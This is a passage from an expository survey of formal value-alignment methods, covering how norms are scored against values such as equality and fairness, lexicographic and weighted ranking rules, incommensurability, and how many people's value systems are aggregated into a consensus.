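| Fixed choice | Less inequality | Equality without loss | Gain without inequality | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | Incremental | Tie | Tie | No tax |
| Ann defects | Incremental | Tie | Tie | No clear winner |
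| Ben cooperates | Incremental | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Ben defects | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental | No tax and incremental |
| None (both random) | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

If equality means less inequality, the incremental tax ranks first whenever one player's choice is fixed. Under the two intermediate readings, it ranks first only when Ben always defects and so comes out ahead of Ann. If Ann cares only about her own gain and always cooperates, she does best without tax, since both taxes then reduce what she earns. The one-third tax never ranks first, and on the "less inequality" reading it ties with having no tax, probably because it shrinks both players' winnings by the same proportion and so hardly changes the ratio between them.

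Sierra and colleagues attribute the ties in the last row to random play by both players, which they say leads to an egalitarian society with no inequality for a norm to correct. This is true of the players' average winnings, but individual games still end unequally. In one random round from (6, 6), there is a 50% chance that exactly one player defects, so the average change is −0.3 without tax and −0.2 with the incremental tax. Over ten rounds, lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out, and the averages shrink to about −0.025 and −0.019 per round, which still slightly favours the incremental tax. This difference was probably too small to count in the published results, but Sierra and colleagues report neither the players' starting wealth nor how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

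### Starting from judged actions

Serramia and colleagues score norms without modelling any states. A norm-promotion function turns their paired judgements, v⁺(a) for performing an action and v⁻(a) for not performing it, into a score for each norm about that action:

- Obliging the action scores (v⁺(a) − v⁻(a)) / 2.
- Prohibiting it scores the same number with the opposite sign.
- Permitting it scores a fraction γ of the score for obliging it, where the person choosing the norms sets γ between 0 and 1.

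Serramia and colleagues list the properties any such function should have, then choose this one because it is simple and has them. For example, if an action is good by a value's standard, obliging or permitting the action must not demote the value, and prohibiting the action must not promote the value. If the action is bad, obliging it must be at least as bad as permitting it.

To score a norm, they multiply its score for each value by that value's importance and add up the results. In their litter example, civility has an importance of 2 and timeliness 1. Obliging people to clean up litter in their way scores 0.4 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness, so its total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. Obliging them to clean up all the litter they see scores 0.5 and −1, for a total of 0. Permitting them to kick litter aside scores −1 and 1, for a total of −1. The first norm is therefore the best. When there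 are many candidate norms, a standard optimisation program finds the combination with the highest total, excluding combinations in which norms contradict or duplicate each other.

They also applied the method to answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They scored norms on divorce and on adoption by same-sex couples for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, using religion and permissiveness as the values. Permitting adoption scored 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and −0.62 in Albania. The method recommended permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania.

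These scores depend on generous assumptions. The survey asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. Serramia and colleagues used the religious respondents' average answer to judge adoption by the standard of religion, and the other respondents' average to judge it by the standard of permissiveness. They present the case to illustrate the method, not as policy advice.

Montes and Sierra describe earlier work by Serramia's group as implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges norms by something other than their outcomes. That work takes the link between norm and value as an input, whereas Montes and Sierra want to measure it from the norm's outcomes. Serramia and colleagues call their 2023 method "inherently utilitarian" because it adds up promotion and demotion and picks the largest total. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first is about where the numbers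 come from and the second is about how the method uses them.

Serramia and colleagues' method gives an obligation to clean up litter the same score whether everybody obeys it or nobody does. Sierra and colleagues' definition could distinguish these cases, but only with a model of how people behave and what state the street ends up in.

### Searching for the best norms

Once norms have scores, a computer can search for the one that scores highest. Montes and Sierra (2021) did this in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* for a simulated society of 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. The agents pay tax into a fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to them. Ten of the agents try to evade the tax every time.

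Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm to choose the tax rate for each of five wealth groups, the share of the fund each group gets back, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the fine. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate rule sets, scores them by simulation, combines the better ones into new candidates and repeats. Each score came from 500 simulated paths of ten steps.

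For this purpose, they redefined alignment to score only the state at the end of a path, instead of averaging the changes along it, because they wanted the viewpoint of a policymaker with long-term targets. They measured equality as one minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. They took fairness to mean that evaders end up poor, and scored it as twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus one.

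The table below shows the results for the best norms. The first row follows from the random initial wealth, which gives a Gini index of about one third and puts about a fifth of the evaders in the poorest fifth.

| Norms | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The norms that are best for equality score −0.28 on fairness, so they are misaligned with it. But without any norms, the society would score even lower, at −0.6. Whether these norms promote or demote fairness therefore depends on the baseline, as with the sick patient.

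In 2022, Montes and Sierra searched again for norms that serve both values, multiplying the two scores, and the best result was 0.66. They also calculated each norm's contribution using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. It averages the improvement a norm brings when it joins each possible combination of the others. The tax rates accounted for 0.50 of a total improvement of about 0.61 in equality. Fines contributed almost nothing to equality, but 0.42 to fairness.

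### Are all steps equally likely?

Sierra and colleagues give every step the same weight and admit that this is unrealistic. They suggest weighting steps by their probability, or giving more weight to important states, such as those in the distant future. Another option would be to look at how much the changes vary, for people who prefer steady progress. (An average over paths also hides when the changes happen and which of them are severe.)

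Barez and Torr's driving example shows how much the assumption can matter. They compare a norm of always driving slowly with a norm of driving fast when it is safe, and calculate safety scores of 0 and about −0.22 respectively. The score of 0 is right only if a car driven slowly always stays safe, but they give that a probability of 0.9. The calculation therefore leaves out the 0.1 probability that the car does not stay safe, which includes any accidents.

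Equal weights are especially awkward for norms, because norms are often meant to change how likely people are to do something. The incremental tax could make Ben more or less likely to defect. Under the tax, defecting against a cooperator earns him only 1 more than cooperating would, instead of 3 more. But the tax also makes mutual cooperation earn the players no more than mutual defection, so they have less reason to sustain it. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Ben defects 40% of the time without the tax. From (6, 6), the expected change in equality is 0.4 × −0.6 = −0.24. If the tax led him to defect 70% of the time, the expected change would be 0.7 × −0.4 = −0.28, and the tax that wins in the published simulation would be worse than no tax.

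Sampling can avoid this problem. If a simulation draws each step according to how people actually behave under the norm, likely paths turn up more often and the plain average over the sample is correct. But it is hard to know how people behave. Montes and Sierra average over simulated outcomes, which is the right form, but their evaders try to evade however large the fine is. A fine can make those agents poorer but can't deter them, so the search could not have found a tax system that works by deterrence.

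### Are values preferences between states?

The 0 for driving slowly also shows a problem with scoring changes in state. A car that stays safe gets a 0, but so would one that stays wrecked. Similarly, if Ann and Ben start out equal, no norm can score above 0 on the "less inequality" reading, even one that keeps them equal forever.

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, dealt with this by scoring the state after each round instead of the change. Their players start with nothing, and each round scores the maximum of 1 as long as they remain equal. They remain equal if both always cooperate or both always defect, although always defecting leaves each of them with half as much as always cooperating. The score is therefore acceptable as a measure of equality alone, but not of how well the players are doing.

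Scoring states has the opposite drawback from scoring changes, since norms get credit for conditions they did nothing to bring about. The simulated tax society scores 0.33 for equality before anyone pays tax. Relative alignment can correct both problems if it compares a norm with having no norm, just as an action can be compared with inaction. The equality norms then score 0.95 − 0.33 = 0.62, and a norm that keeps a car safe gets credit if the car would otherwise have crashed.

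Relative alignment doesn't help with values that concern how people reach a state, such as honouring one's promises. Fairness may be another. The norms that scored 0.93 for fairness take 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest groups at every step, and give most of it to groups in the middle. They score well because evaders who escape detection tend to become rich. But law-abiding people in the same groups pay the same rates, and Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the norms impoverish many of them. This doesn't lower the score, which depends only on where the evaders end up.

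Most people would say that a fair tax authority treats people according to their past actions. Montes and Sierra could include this by recording in each state how much every agent has paid without owing it, and lowering the score accordingly. This would leave the definition unchanged, but someone would have to notice the omission, which in this case became visible only after the search had exploited it.

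### Is more alignment better?

When alignment is a number, choosing the option with the highest total can neglect the most important values. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, describe mediocre norms, which do nothing for those values but slightly promote some others. A set with enough mediocre norms can have a higher total than a smaller set that promotes what people care about most. Five norms that score 0.4 each, for example, would beat one norm that scores 1.6 and protects safety. Serramia and colleagues prefer to rank sets of norms by the importance of the values they promote, without adding anything up.

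van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reject the goal of maximising alignment altogether. They are concerned with robots that continue to learn new skills after their designers have released them. Their argument begins with four reasons why nobody can fully align such a robot with human values:

- Nobody has undisputed authority to choose the values.
- A short list of values leaves much open to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts.
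- Values change over time.
- Designers may be unable to encode or teach values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

Some misalignment will therefore remain. Van Lier and colleagues dispute the assumption, made by people who try to maximise alignment, that closer alignment makes a system's behaviour more acceptable, because even a very closely aligned system may learn to do something unacceptable. For example, a household robot could respect its owner's wishes in almost everything and still learn one habit that endangers a child.

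They propose asking when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, and compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits the height of the equipment, puts soft ground underneath and removes sharp edges. Similarly, the risk that remains after all precautions must be limited and publicly justifiable, and the assessment must be open to revision when circumstances change.

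Someone who favours graded measures can accept much of this argument. It shows that a high score is not sufficient for acceptable behaviour, but not that scores are useless. Van Lier and colleagues themselves say that the likelihood and severity of harm are central to whether a risk is limited, and both come in degrees. Even if full alignment is impossible, a designer has to choose between imperfect robots and needs some way to tell which is less dangerous.

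A defender can also combine the score with a minimum. Montes and Sierra (2021) call a set of values compatible to degree d under some norms if the alignment with every one of those values is at least d. The norms best for equality reach only −0.28 because of their fairness score, while the norms best for fairness reach 0.60. A policymaker who required at least 0.5 for each value would reject the equality norms despite their equality score of 0.95. If the concern is averaging, the policymaker could instead set a minimum for the worst state on a path. Montes and Sierra mention scoring paths by their minimum as an alternative.

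This answers the objection about the household robot if the designers foresaw the dangerous habit and included it in what they measure. They may not have done so for a robot that learns things nobody anticipated. Van Lier and colleagues have this case in mind when they demand that people be able to revise the assessment, and a numerical minimum does not replace that ability.

The demand for justification is also hard to turn into a minimum score. van Lier and colleagues point out that a small risk can still be unfair, for instance when it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. A defender could add fair distribution of risk as another value with its own minimum. But it also matters whether the people exposed to the risk had any say in accepting it, and this can differ between two robots with identical scores on every value.

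## From several values to one person's ranking of options

A minimum score for each value can rule options out, but several options may pass, and each may be best on a different value. Choosing among them requires a rule that combines a person's judgements under separate values into one ranking. These rules differ mainly in how much of one value they let a person give up for another.

### Groundings and value systems

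Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, describe such rules in general terms, as do Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in the 2026 paper with the two car routes. They start with an alignment function for each value, which gives every option a number for how well it does by that value's standard. It works like α_i(v,a), except that the number need not lie between −1 and 1, and there is no i because everyone shares the function. The numbers for one option, side by side, form the grounding of the values:

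G(a) = (α(v₁,a), …, α(v_m,a))

A value such as efficiency is only a label until someone grounds it by defining it for a particular setting, for example as travel time for car trips. In the example, G lists efficiency first and sustainability second, with G(city) = (−1.8, −2.0) and G(highway) = (−2.1, −1.2).

A person's value system, in this terminology, is a weak order over the options that derives from the grounding. (Lera-Leri and colleagues use the same term for the judgements and priorities that go into such a ranking.) A value-system function represents the order with a single number per option:

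F_i(a) = f_i(α(v₁,a), …, α(v_m,a))

Option b is at least as good as option a for person i exactly when F_i(b) ≥ F_i(a). People differ in their combining function f_i. A traveller who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability might have f(x,y) = 2x + y. The city route gets −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so she takes the highway, even though the city route scores higher on efficiency, which matters more to her.

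Many functions can produce the same ranking. Weights of 2 and 1 rank the routes just as 2/3 and 1/3 do. If the weights sum to one, any efficiency weight below about 0.73 puts the highway first, so somebody who watches her take it learns only that her efficiency weight is below that number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to infer value systems from people's choices, so they aim only for a function that produces the right ranking.

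The shared grounding is a strong assumption. Two of the Frisian residents disagreed about whether clustering turbines protects the landscape, and a model with one grounding would have to misrepresent this as a difference in priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people can understand a value such as fairness in different ways, but point out that in some fields, such as medicine, they largely agree. The 2025 paper also includes a check on the assumption, in which people compare pairs of options by one value at a time and the researchers count how often the grounding gives the same answer.

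The definition puts no condition on f_i, so it allows a person to prefer an option that is worse by every value. Both papers then use only weighted sums without negative weights, which excludes such a person but also some people with reasonable preferences.

### The most important value first

Suppose the council has narrowed its choice to two layouts for a wind farm, and a resident judges them as follows:

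| Layout | Safety | Landscape |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.9 |

She considers safety more important than the landscape. A lexicographic rule compares options by the most important value and uses the next only to break ties. It puts A first because of a difference of 0.01 in safety, and the difference of 1.8 in the landscape has no effect.

An advantage of this rule is that it needs only a ranking of the values, not weights. It suits anyone who thinks that even the most beautiful view couldn't justify the slightest extra danger, but few people act as if they think this. For example, people drive to places with nice views. Also, when scores are precise, exact ties are rare, so the less important values hardly ever affect the ranking of the options.

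An obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences intransitive. Suppose differences in safety below 0.05 don't count, and consider three layouts with safety and landscape scores of (0.50, 0.9), (0.54, 0) and (0.58, −0.9). The first beats the second and the second beats the third, both because of the landscape. But the third beats the first on safety, since their difference of 0.08 is above the threshold. These preferences form a cycle, so they cannot be a weak order.

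Sorting the scores into bands avoids the circle, because all options in a band tie. If 0.50 and 0.51 fall in the same band, B comes first. But the ranking then depends on where the bands begin, and a boundary at 0.505 would put A first again.

### Ranking with labels

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues argue that people should work with bands from the start, because it is hard to quantify how strongly a norm promotes a value and trying to do so can bias the result. They consider labels such as "promotes" and "strongly promotes" easier to assign, so they want a rule that needs only these labels and a ranking of the values.

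They found one in social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. In 2017 Moretti and Öztürk introduced the social ranking, which turns a ranking of groups into a ranking of the individuals in them. A manager who knows which project teams did best could use it to rank the employees. Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti later proposed a version called lex-cel. It ranks individuals by how many of the best groups they belong to, breaks ties by how many of the second-best groups, and so on. They proved that lex-cel is the only method with four properties they considered desirable, including that membership of the worst groups makes no difference.

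In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) treat each value as the group of norms that promote it. Ranking the values therefore ranks these groups, and lex-cel turns that ranking into a ranking of norms. To compare two sets of norms, they count the top-ranked norms in each, then the norms of the next rank, and so on.

In their example, a country chooses the rules for its airport borders. Letting everyone cross freely promotes free movement. Six other norms promote safety, such as showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a customs form, and none of them is compatible with free crossing. If free movement ranks above safety, free crossing is preferred to any set of the safety norms, because no such set contains a top-ranked norm.

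*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the opposite answer. Its method assigns a utility of 2 to free movement and 1 to safety, then adds up the utilities of the norms. A passport, a security check and a customs form total 3, more than the 2 for free movement. Serramia and colleagues object that this contradicts the ranking of the values.

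That is a good objection to these utilities, which come from a formula and not from anyone's judgement of how much free movement matters. It is less clearly an objection to weights in general. The 2020 method itself uses weights to compute the best set of norms. It gives the open border a weight of 7 and each of the six checks a weight of 1, so the checks together cannot outweigh the open border. A weighted sum with sufficiently unequal weights can reproduce any lexicographic ranking of finitely many options. For the resident's weighted sum to put layout A first, safety would need more than 180 times the weight of the landscape.

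The 2020 method records only whether a norm promotes a value. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, add demotion and degrees. Their rule works as follows:

1. Put values that are equally important in the same tier.
2. For each tier, count the values that the option strongly promotes and subtract the number that it strongly demotes. Do the same for each weaker pair of labels.
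3. Compare the options by these counts lexicographically, starting with the top tier and, within each tier, with the strongest labels.

They illustrate it with norms for hospital admission, where the right to life ranks above austerity:

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | Strongly promotes | Strongly demotes |
| Admit the young | Promotes | Demotes |
| Turn away the elderly | Strongly demotes | Strongly promotes |
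| Turn away everyone | Strongly demotes | Strongly promotes |

The new rule selects the norm of admitting everyone. The 2020 method would select the norms of admitting the young and turning away the elderly, because together they promote both values and the method ignores demotion. The 2018 method would select only the norm of admitting the young, which has a utility of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for admitting everyone.

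The 2020 method's failure shows that a rule has to count harm. The 2018 method's failure again depends on its weights. Admitting everyone scores 1 for the right to life and −1 for austerity, while admitting the young scores 0.7 and −0.2. A weighted sum ranks admitting everyone first if the right to life has more than about 2.7 times the weight of austerity, and most people would probably give it a much higher weight than that.

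The 2023 rule also gives odd results. Serramia and colleagues designed it so that no number of moderate labels can balance a strong one, even among equally important values. Suppose there are ten such values. One option strongly promotes the first and demotes the other nine, and another promotes all ten. The first option wins because it has the only strong label. Serramia and colleagues say that whether to rank labels so strictly depends on the application, but this result seems at least as bad as letting several mediocre norms outweigh a good one.

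Labels still require comparing amounts across values, which they were supposed to make unnecessary. Within a tier, strongly promoting one value cancels out strongly demoting another, which makes sense only if "strongly" stands for about the same amount in both cases.

### Weighted sums and their scales

If the resident gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the landscape 0.4, the weighted sums for the two layouts are:

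- A: 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × (−0.9) = −0.054
- B: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

B wins easily, although safety has the larger weight. Most people would probably want this result, but it depends on the scales being right.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of a combining function depends on the units. Suppose the travel times of the two car routes are converted from hours to minutes. The efficiency scores become −108 for the city and −126 for the highway, and 2x + y gives −218 and −253.2. The city route now comes first, although neither the roads nor the traveller has changed. To keep her original ranking, she would have to divide the weight of efficiency by 60. A weight is an exchange rate between units, so "efficiency is twice as important as sustainability" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how much of each is being compared.

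A common scale from −1 to 1 looks like a solution, but somebody still has to say what a 1 stands for. It could be the strongest promotion imaginable, or just the best result among the options available. Many methods use the second approach and rescale each value so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

| Layout | Safety | Landscape | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
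| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A now ranks first with the same weights, because the rescaling stretched a difference of 0.01 in safety into a whole unit. The new scale works if the weight of safety reflects how much the gap in safety between these two layouts matters. To keep her earlier exchange rate, the resident would have to lower that weight from 0.6 to about 0.008.

Rescaling also makes the ranking of two options depend on a third. Adding a layout C that scores −1 for safety and 0 for the landscape greatly widens the range of safety scores, so B's rescaled safety score rises from 0 to about 0.99. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B's total is now 0.996, A's is still 0.6 and C's is 0.2. B now ranks above A because C was added, even though C itself ranks last.

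Even with well-chosen scales, some people's preferences don't fit a weighted sum. Take three options with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Whatever the weights, one of the first two options totals at least 0.5, so the balanced option never comes first, but someone who wants tolerable results on both values could reasonably prefer it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that assuming a weighted sum limits the value systems they can represent. They use one because it lets a large gain in one value make up for a small loss in another, and because it makes sequences of actions easier to evaluate.

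### Values without an exchange rate

Some people would refuse to name an exchange rate between safety and the landscape, and they may be right that none exists. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper that incommensurable values can make people's preferences incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked. But they define a value system as a weak order, which ranks every pair.

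A person who thinks neither of two options is better does not necessarily consider them equally good. Suppose a resident has to choose between saving an old avenue of trees and building a safer school crossing, and thinks neither is better. If she considered them equally good, she would have to think a slightly improved crossing, such as one with an extra lamp, was better than the trees. But she may well think neither of these is better either. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. No value-system function can reproduce it. The function would have to give the trees and the original crossing the same number and the improved crossing a higher one, which would rank the improved crossing above the trees.

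People's choices don't always reveal an exchange rate between their values, so it isn't enough to reply that they have to choose anyway. A researcher can infer a weight from the resident's vote for the trees or the crossing. But she might vote for the trees today and the crossing next week without having changed her mind about anything, and the researcher would then credit her with a precise opinion that she doesn't hold. Having to choose shows only that she needs some way of choosing, which could be tossing a coin.

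Lexicographic rules need no exchange rate between values, but they make the problem worse. They still rank every pair of options, and if safety is ranked first, any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any loss of landscape. Someone who doubts that the two values are comparable has even less reason to accept this than to accept a weight of 0.6.

A better reply is that the values are comparable, but only roughly. Philosophers disagree about what this means. John Broome has argued that it can be vague which of two options is better, and Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", which differs from being equally good. An agent's designer can represent rough comparability without settling this disagreement, by using a range of weights and ranking one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range.

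Suppose the crossing scores 0.8 for safety and 0 for the landscape, the trees score 0 for safety and 0.8 for the landscape, and the weight of safety is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The crossing is better if the weight is above 0.5 and the trees are better if it is below, so neither ranks above the other. Raising the crossing's safety score to 0.85 makes it better than the original crossing at every weight. But the trees are still better than the improved crossing at weights below about 0.485, so the two remain unranked, as in Raz's pattern.

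An agent with such preferences sometimes has no best option. It can also make a series of swaps that leaves it with something worse than it started with. For example, it could swap the improved crossing for the trees, since neither is better, and then swap the trees for the original crossing. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

### Ranking without fixed weights

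López-García, Criado and Such (2026), in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, also use a range of weights, though for a different reason. They think people bias the result when they fix the weights in advance. In their method, Rankzzy, stakeholders set a lower and upper bound for each weight, and a computer finds the lowest and highest score each option can get within those bounds.

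Suppose the weight of safety can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and the landscape gets the rest. On the original scales, the two layouts have these ranges:

| Layout | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.195 | 0.369 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Even B's lowest score is above A's highest, so B wins at every admissible weight and nobody has to agree on an exact one.

Rankzzy itself would not reach this result, because it first rescales each value across the options. With exact numbers and a simple weighted sum, A then scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and B between 0.1 and 0.5, so A comes first. Weight bounds of 0.5 and 0.9 may be sensible on the original scale, but they are far too high when a whole unit of safety stands for a difference of 0.01. Using a range instead of a single weight does not correct for the change of scale.

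Rankzzy also allows for vague judgements, which it represents as fuzzy numbers. Each one here has four corners. Values between the middle two fit the judgement completely, and the fit falls to zero at the outer two. In an illustrative example, a university compares multiple-choice and open-answer exams by fairness and cost, and asks its academics whether each type is fair, neutral or unfair. "Fair" stands for (0.6, 0.8, 1, 1), "neutral" for (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and "unfair" for (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4). For multiple-choice exams, 7% answer fair, 45% neutral and 48% unfair, and the weighted average of the three numbers is (0.132, 0.236, 0.436, 0.622). Open-answer exams, which 79% consider fair, get (0.510, 0.704, 0.904, 0.946).

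To combine the values, López-García and colleagues use a generalised mean:

score(a) = (sum over values of w(v) · x(v,a)^q)^(1/q)

Here x(v,a) is the rescaled judgement and q is an exponent the user chooses (the paper calls it p). With q = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. The lower q is, the more the score depends on the value on which the option does worst, so a low q can favour the balanced option that no weighted sum puts first. A high q favours options that do very well on one value.

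The result is still a fuzzy number, which Rankzzy converts to an ordinary number by measuring the distance of its four corners from zero. It then combines the lowest and highest scores, using a parameter ν to set how much the highest counts, from 0 for a pessimist to 1 for an optimist. With q = 1 and ν = 0.5, the multiple-choice exam gets 1.018 and the open-answer exam 1.457.

The published calculation appears to treat higher costs as better, since the multiple-choice exam takes more hours but gets the higher score for cost. Correcting this would only increase the open-answer exam's lead. More generally, the lowest scores in this example use the lower bounds of both weights, and the highest scores use both upper bounds. The ranges therefore don't show what happens if fairness becomes more important and cost less important, which is what people who disagree about priorities would want to know.

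Measuring the distance from zero also favours vague scores. An exact score of 0.5 has four corners at 0.5 and a distance of 1. A vague score with corners at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 has the same centre but a distance of about 1.22. Other things being equal, a wind farm whose safety is in doubt would rank above one that experts agree is moderately safe. Setting ν to 0 doesn't prevent this, because ν concerns doubts about the weights.

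López-García and colleagues tested Rankzzy on random data. It took less than 5 seconds on average for problems with up to 23 values, and 34 seconds in the slowest case, which had 50 options and 40 values. They also compared its rankings with those of TOPSIS, a standard method that ranks options by how close they are to an ideal option and how far they are from the worst possible one. In 50 random problems, the median correlation between the rankings was above 0.745 for three of the four exponents they tried, meaning the two methods agreed on about 87% of pairs of options. Agreement was weaker for the fourth, q = 2. Because the data were random, these tests don't show whether people would accept Rankzzy's rankings.

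A user of Rankzzy still has to make many of the choices that fixed weights would require. In the exam example, the stakeholders wanted fairness to play a major role, so its weight can range from 0.6 to 1, while the weight of cost can range from 0.1 to 0.3. Somebody also has to decide which numbers represent "fair" and choose q and ν.

The choice of ν alone can change which option ranks first. Suppose a layout D scores 0.6 for both safety and the landscape. On the original scales, its weighted sum is 0.6 whatever the weights are, while B's ranges from 0.54 to 0.70. A pessimist ranks D first because B could score as low as 0.54, but with ν = 0.5, B gets 0.62 and ranks first. Caring about safety and the landscape gives the resident no reason to prefer one value of ν to another.

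Blending the lowest and highest scores also hides that the order of B and D depends on her priorities. B is better if the weight of safety is below 0.75, and D is better if it is above. She may be able to say which side of 0.75 she is on, even if she cannot name an exact weight.

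## Combining many people's value systems into one

A municipality's priorities have to come from its residents, who disagree about what matters and about what each policy would do. To rank options for the whole group, somebody has to combine the residents' value systems into one. Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022 and extended it in 2024. They use the term "consensus value system" for the value system closest to everyone's, even if nobody has agreed to it. The result can change a great deal depending on how one measures closeness.

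### Minimising disagreement

Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that everyone considers the same values and the same options, so people differ only in their judgements and priorities. They aggregate these separately. For the judgements, they find the numbers α_S(v,a) that minimise

U_p = (sum over people, values and actions of k_i · |α_i(v,a) − α_S(v,a)|^p)^(1/p)

Here k_i is the influence weight of person i, and p ≥ 1 is the distance parameter. The same formula, with priorities in place of judgements, gives the consensus priorities.

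The difference |α_i − α_S| is a person's disagreement with the consensus about one action and one value. The exponent p determines how much large disagreements count relative to small ones. With p = 1, a disagreement of 1 counts as much as two disagreements of 0.5. With p = 2 it counts as much as four, and with p = 3 as much as eight. With p = ∞, only the largest disagreement matters.

Suppose five residents with equal influence judge how far clustering the turbines promotes the landscape, and their answers are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9.

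| p | Consensus | Sum of disagreements | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 3.03 | 1.02 |
| ∞ | −0.05 | 3.55 | 0.85 |

With p = 1, the consensus is the median, the middle answer in order of size, which is 0.6. Raising it to 0.61 would bring it closer to one resident's answer and take it further from the other four. With p = 2, the consensus is the mean. With p = ∞, it is the midpoint between the highest and lowest answers, and the other three have no effect. Four of the five residents think that clustering helps the landscape, yet with p = ∞ the consensus is slightly negative, meaning that clustering does slight harm. The consensus changes from positive to negative between p = 5 and p = 6.

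The formula comes from research on group decisions. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, derived three principles from the minimisation of such a distance. They associate p = 1 with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and p = ∞ with John Rawls, who wanted institutions to benefit the worst off. The principle they associate with Marx puts everyone equally far from the consensus. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because it often has no solution. (No number is equally far from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for instance.)

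González-Pachón and Romero could calculate the consensus only for p = 1 and p = ∞. To cover the values in between, Lera-Leri and colleagues restate the task as ℓp-regression, a standard problem in which one looks for the x that brings Ax as close as possible to b:

minimise ‖Ax − b‖_p

The vector x contains the unknown consensus numbers, and b lists everyone's judgements in one column. A is a stack of identity matrices, one per person, so each row pairs one consensus number with one person's judgement. Multiplying each person's rows by k_i^(1/p) accounts for that person's influence.

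The solution method depends on p. Linear programming works for p = 1 and p = ∞. For p = 2, Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the solution is the mean of everyone's numbers, weighted by influence. For any other p, they use iteratively reweighted least squares, which replaces the problem with a series of weighted means. In its simplest form, each round weights every judgement by its distance from the current consensus, raised to the power p − 2, and takes the weighted mean.

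This simple form can fail. With p = 3 and the five residents, starting from the mean of 0.32 makes it alternate forever between −0.12 and 0.32, when the right answer is 0.12. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore use a version from 2019 that always converges. There is also an easier way for finite p. Because no row involves more than one unknown, one can find each consensus number separately by trying values and moving towards the lower total.

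### Priorities have to fit together

A consensus about one judgement can be any number between −1 and 1, but priorities depend on each other. Suppose three residents each care about only one value, each a different one, so their priorities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every value is 0, so with p = 1 the consensus gives every value a priority of 0. The mean gives each value a priority of 1/3.

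Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid this by describing priorities in other ways. In the Dutch study, they aggregate each value's position in people's rankings. In the European study, they use pairwise comparisons, where a number from 0 to 1 records how strongly someone prefers one value to another and 0.5 means indifference.

Pairwise comparisons lead to a different problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Say three residents rank the landscape, cost and self-determination as follows:

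- Landscape, cost, self-determination
- Cost, self-determination, landscape
- Self-determination, landscape, cost

Two of the three prefer the landscape to cost, two prefer cost to self-determination, and two prefer self-determination to the landscape. If everyone answers each comparison with a 0 or a 1, the consensus is a cycle for both p = 1 and p = 2, so it isn't a weak order. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) lets the user require that the consensus be a ranking, which may increase the total disagreement. The European study compares only two values, which can't form a cycle.

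### Estimating what people value

The method needs everyone's value system, but few people could write theirs down. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues estimated the value systems of participants in the Frisian energy consultation from the points participants gave to the six policies and the reasons they wrote. Liscio and colleagues report that 876 of the 1,376 participants gave at least one reason, for a total of 3,229 reasons.

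Four annotators marked the values in these reasons and agreed on a list of 18. Siebert and colleagues kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 reasons for that policy. A participant's score for a value is the sum of the points she gave to the policies it is relevant to.

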